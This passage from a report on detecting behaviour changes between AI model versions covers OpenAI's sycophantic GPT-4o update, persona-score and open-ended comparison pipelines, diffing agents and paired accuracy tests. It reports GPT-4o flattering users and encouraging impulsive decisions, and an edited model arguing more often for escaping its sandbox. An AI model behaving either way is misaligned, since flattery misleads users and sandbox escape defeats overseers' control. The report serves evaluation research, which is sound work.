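Targeted evaluations fail in a different way, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release.

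| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Overall impression of the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

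OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but these focused mainly on harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI could have named this behaviour in advance, because it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

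The user trial measured preference, which was a poor guide here because people often like agreeable answers. The update had also been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same kind of rating could not provide an independent check on the result. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

The expert testers ran the only open-ended check in the process, and it was the only check to give any warning. But they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their vague impression against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

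The rollout started on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In hindsight, the testers may get too much credit. OpenAI does not say how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they found something slightly off in every new version, their warning would have carried little information. The case is good evidence that people can sense a change that the scores miss, but it gives little indication of how far to trust such impressions.

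OpenAI responded by strengthening both kinds of test. It added evaluations of sycophancy to the release process and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good.

### Persona scores and free text

Even an evaluation on the right subject can miss a change if it measures the answers too narrowly. Pope and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on their model with ten edited facts. By the usual measures for such edits, the edits succeeded, with the share of correct answers to the edited questions rising from 36% to 98%. The model's probability of agreeing with the persona statements changed by only about 0.015 on average across 135 categories. Yet the open-ended pipeline, which proposes descriptions and checks them on new responses, validated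 an average of 41 differences on the same statements.

The table shows three of them. The AUC is for the full description, tested on new statements from the same category.

| Subject of the statements | Change in probability of agreeing | AUC | Original model's free text | Edited model's free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.005 | 0.73 | Tells personal stories about distress and coping | Offers diagnoses and named rating scales |
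| Maximising one's impact on the world | −0.006 | 0.60 | Stresses practical limits and relationships | Usually endorses spending every resource on ambitious goals |
| Escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment) | −0.011 | 0.58 | Treats the sandbox as a safety tool | Treats it as imprisonment and argues more often for escape |

A safety team would worry more about the change in the sandbox answers than about the rating scales, but the AUC for that change is low, so the two models' responses overlapped heavily. The total of 41 also fell to about 15 when a Gemini model scored the responses.

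The fixed scores and the pipeline measured largely different things. Across categories, the size of the change in the persona score had almost no correlation with the AUC. The same was true of the model trained on another model's written reasoning. Its probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements rose by only 0.04, but the description of the change in its answers had an AUC of 0.90. It now analysed the statements step by step, while the original model had bluntly endorsed or rejected them. On statements against LGBTQ rights, the probability of agreeing fell by 0.32, but the AUC was lower, at 0.73.

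In one case, the fixed score changed but the pipeline found no difference. After the model was trained to forget Harry Potter, its probability of agreeing with utilitarian statements changed by 0.09, but no description of the persona responses passed. A small shift in how often a model agrees may be hard to recognise in single responses, even though an average over 1,000 statements shows it clearly.

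The persona score used only the first word of an answer, while the pipeline used the whole text, so the comparison reflects more than the difference between targeted and open-ended testing. A targeted evaluation that searched the free text for rating scales would have easily detected the most common side effect of the edits. Pope and colleagues recommend using their pipeline alongside benchmarks and targeted tests rather than replacing them.

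### Auditing one version or comparing two

An agent can also search for strange behaviour in the new version alone. This search is open-ended because nobody tells the agent which behaviour to look for, but the agent can compare what it sees only with its own idea of what is normal. To test whether access to the old version helps, Google DeepMind gave the same task to its diffing agents, which can question both versions, and to nearly identical agents that could question only the new one.

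The researchers had to use subtle changes because the single-model agents often spotted obvious ones. The altered model used the opposite of its usual convention for typesetting mathematics, indented Python code differently, or gave answers about 10% longer than usual. Each change applied only when the prompt met a certain condition. To keep everything else the same, the model first answered normally and then rewrote its answer to include the change.

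The diffing agents did better than the single-model agents for almost every combination of change and condition. This is expected, since an agent can't tell that answers have become 10% longer without knowing how long they used to be. When the planted change was in the Python indentation, one single-model agent instead reported that the model named nearly all the dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby. This may well be true, but the agent could not know whether the old version did the same.

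A single-model audit checks whether the new version does anything objectionable, rather than whether it differs from the old one. It can find a fault that both versions share, which a comparison would miss. But it is worth keeping the old version available, or at least a large stock of its responses, to detect changes.

Diffing agents do not replace ordinary benchmarks. The agents found that the Gemma model trained to assume a female user gave shorter, less structured answers and no longer explained its code. Google DeepMind thinks standard tests of ability might also have revealed this loss of quality.

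### Accuracy tests that compare each question

Targeted evaluations can detect much smaller changes when they compare the two versions on each question instead of comparing total scores. Kübler and colleagues presented such a test at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It is based on a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

The test uses only the questions that exactly one version gets right. Let b be the number that only the old version gets right, and c the number that only the new version gets right. If the versions are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one, so the p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

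For the Llama model whose accuracy fell by 0.79 points, the two versions disagreed on 9% of 25,282 questions. Only the old version was right on about 1,240 of these, and only the new version on about 1,040. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. Treating the two accuracy scores as independent would have raised the standard error of the difference from 0.19 to 0.44 points.

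Kübler and colleagues also reran the original model under conditions that should not affect accuracy, such as different chips or serving software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers switched from right to wrong or back, but the test correctly found no loss in any of the four runs. The evidence for a loss of about 0.3 points in a larger Llama model is much weaker. The p-value was 0.025 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.076 under one of their two other ways of combining the benchmarks.

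The other two methods are useful when a loss affects only one benchmark. One is Fisher's method. The other takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to correct for having picked the worst. For a copy of the smaller Llama model with 8-bit weights, accuracy fell by 0.11 points overall and the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the p-value based on the worst benchmark was 0.014. Counting a loss when any of the three methods gives a p-value below 0.05 can raise the false positive rate to as much as 15%, although it was usually lower in simulations.

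The test detects only lower accuracy, so it can miss other changes in behaviour. Another compressed copy of the same model switched answers on 8.7% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out and the test found no drop. That is the right result if the tester only wants to know whether the model got worse. But 8.7% is at least three times the rate in reruns of the original, which suggests the copy did behave differently. Kübler and colleagues object that there is no principled limit on how many answers may switch. A same-version control can provide one, if the tester repeats it often enough to see how much the rate varies.

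They also suggest saving money by dropping questions that the original model always gets right or always gets wrong. When they asked it 12,032 questions from one benchmark ten times each, with a little randomness, it was this consistent on 5,604 of them. Dropping such questions nearly halves the cost and still keeps 86% to 89% of the switches that compression caused. But dropping the questions that the old version always gets right hides new failures on easy questions, which users may mind most.

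### Small average gains that hide losses

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, went further and asked which individual questions had changed. The method comes from clinical psychology, where therapists use a reliable change index to decide whether a patient has improved by more than the error in the questionnaire. The index for a question is

(new success rate − old success rate) / S,

where S is the typical chance error in the difference. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

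Cacioli gave two pairs of models 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each model every question ten times. Cacioli excluded questions from the analysis if both models in a pair were always right or always wrong.

| Update | Change in average accuracy | Questions that improved | Questions that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +1.6 points | 321 | 270 |
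| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | +2.8 points | 306 | 254 |

Llama 3.1 declined on more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen 3 did the same in law. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average could have got a worse model for its purposes.

These counts are probably too high. Cacioli used a single value of S for all the questions in a pair, and for Llama it was so small that a change of two answers in ten counted as reliable. If two identical versions each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores over ten attempts will differ by at least two about half the time. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, chance alone could produce as many as 299 declines for Qwen, more than the 254 observed. The paper also reports inconsistent totals for Llama, with 591 changed questions in one analysis and about 425 in others.

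The sizes of the changes are stronger evidence. Among the questions where Qwen's answers changed, the median change was nine answers in ten, which two identical versions would almost never produce. For Llama, it was five in ten, which identical versions would produce at most about 4% of the time. Behavior must therefore have changed on many individual questions, though the exact number is uncertain.

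Cacioli also compared the Llama results with the usual practice of asking each question once at temperature zero. That method showed no change on 42% of the questions that the index classed as changed. Of the questions whose single answer switched between right and wrong, the index classed 25% as not reliably changed. Repeating each question takes more computation, but it makes an ordinary benchmark somewhat open-ended, since the tester does not have to guess which subjects will get worse. The benchmark still measures only whether the answers are correct.

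### Using the two in sequence

Known dangers should have targeted evaluations from the start. A company that already worries about bad medical advice has no reason to wait for an open-ended test to reveal it by chance. Paired tests on existing benchmarks also take little extra work, because they reuse answers the company has already collected.

An open-ended search can run alongside targeted evaluations, using broad prompts, diffing agents and people who read the responses. Testers can then write targeted tests for the differences it finds. Pope and colleagues suggest using their validated descriptions this way, to decide what to examine next with targeted questions or ordinary benchmarks. Once a tester can name a difference and knows which prompts bring it out, a few dozen new responses may be enough to confirm it.

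OpenAI could have followed up its testers' unease about GPT-4o with targeted tests. The testers might have marked the responses that felt off and proposed, say, seven explanations, including flattery, length and excessive enthusiasm. Other people could then have compared fresh pairs of responses, without knowing which version wrote which, and judged which was more flattering, longer, more enthusiastic and so on. With a Bonferroni correction for the seven questions, about 43 pairs, used for all seven questions, would give 80% power to detect any one difference with a d′ of 1. The best prompts would be ones that invite flattery, such as requests for an opinion on a business plan.

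If a confirmed difference matters, developers can then add a test for it to the evaluations that every later version has to pass, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. They still have to repeat the open-ended search for each new version, because the next update may change something else.
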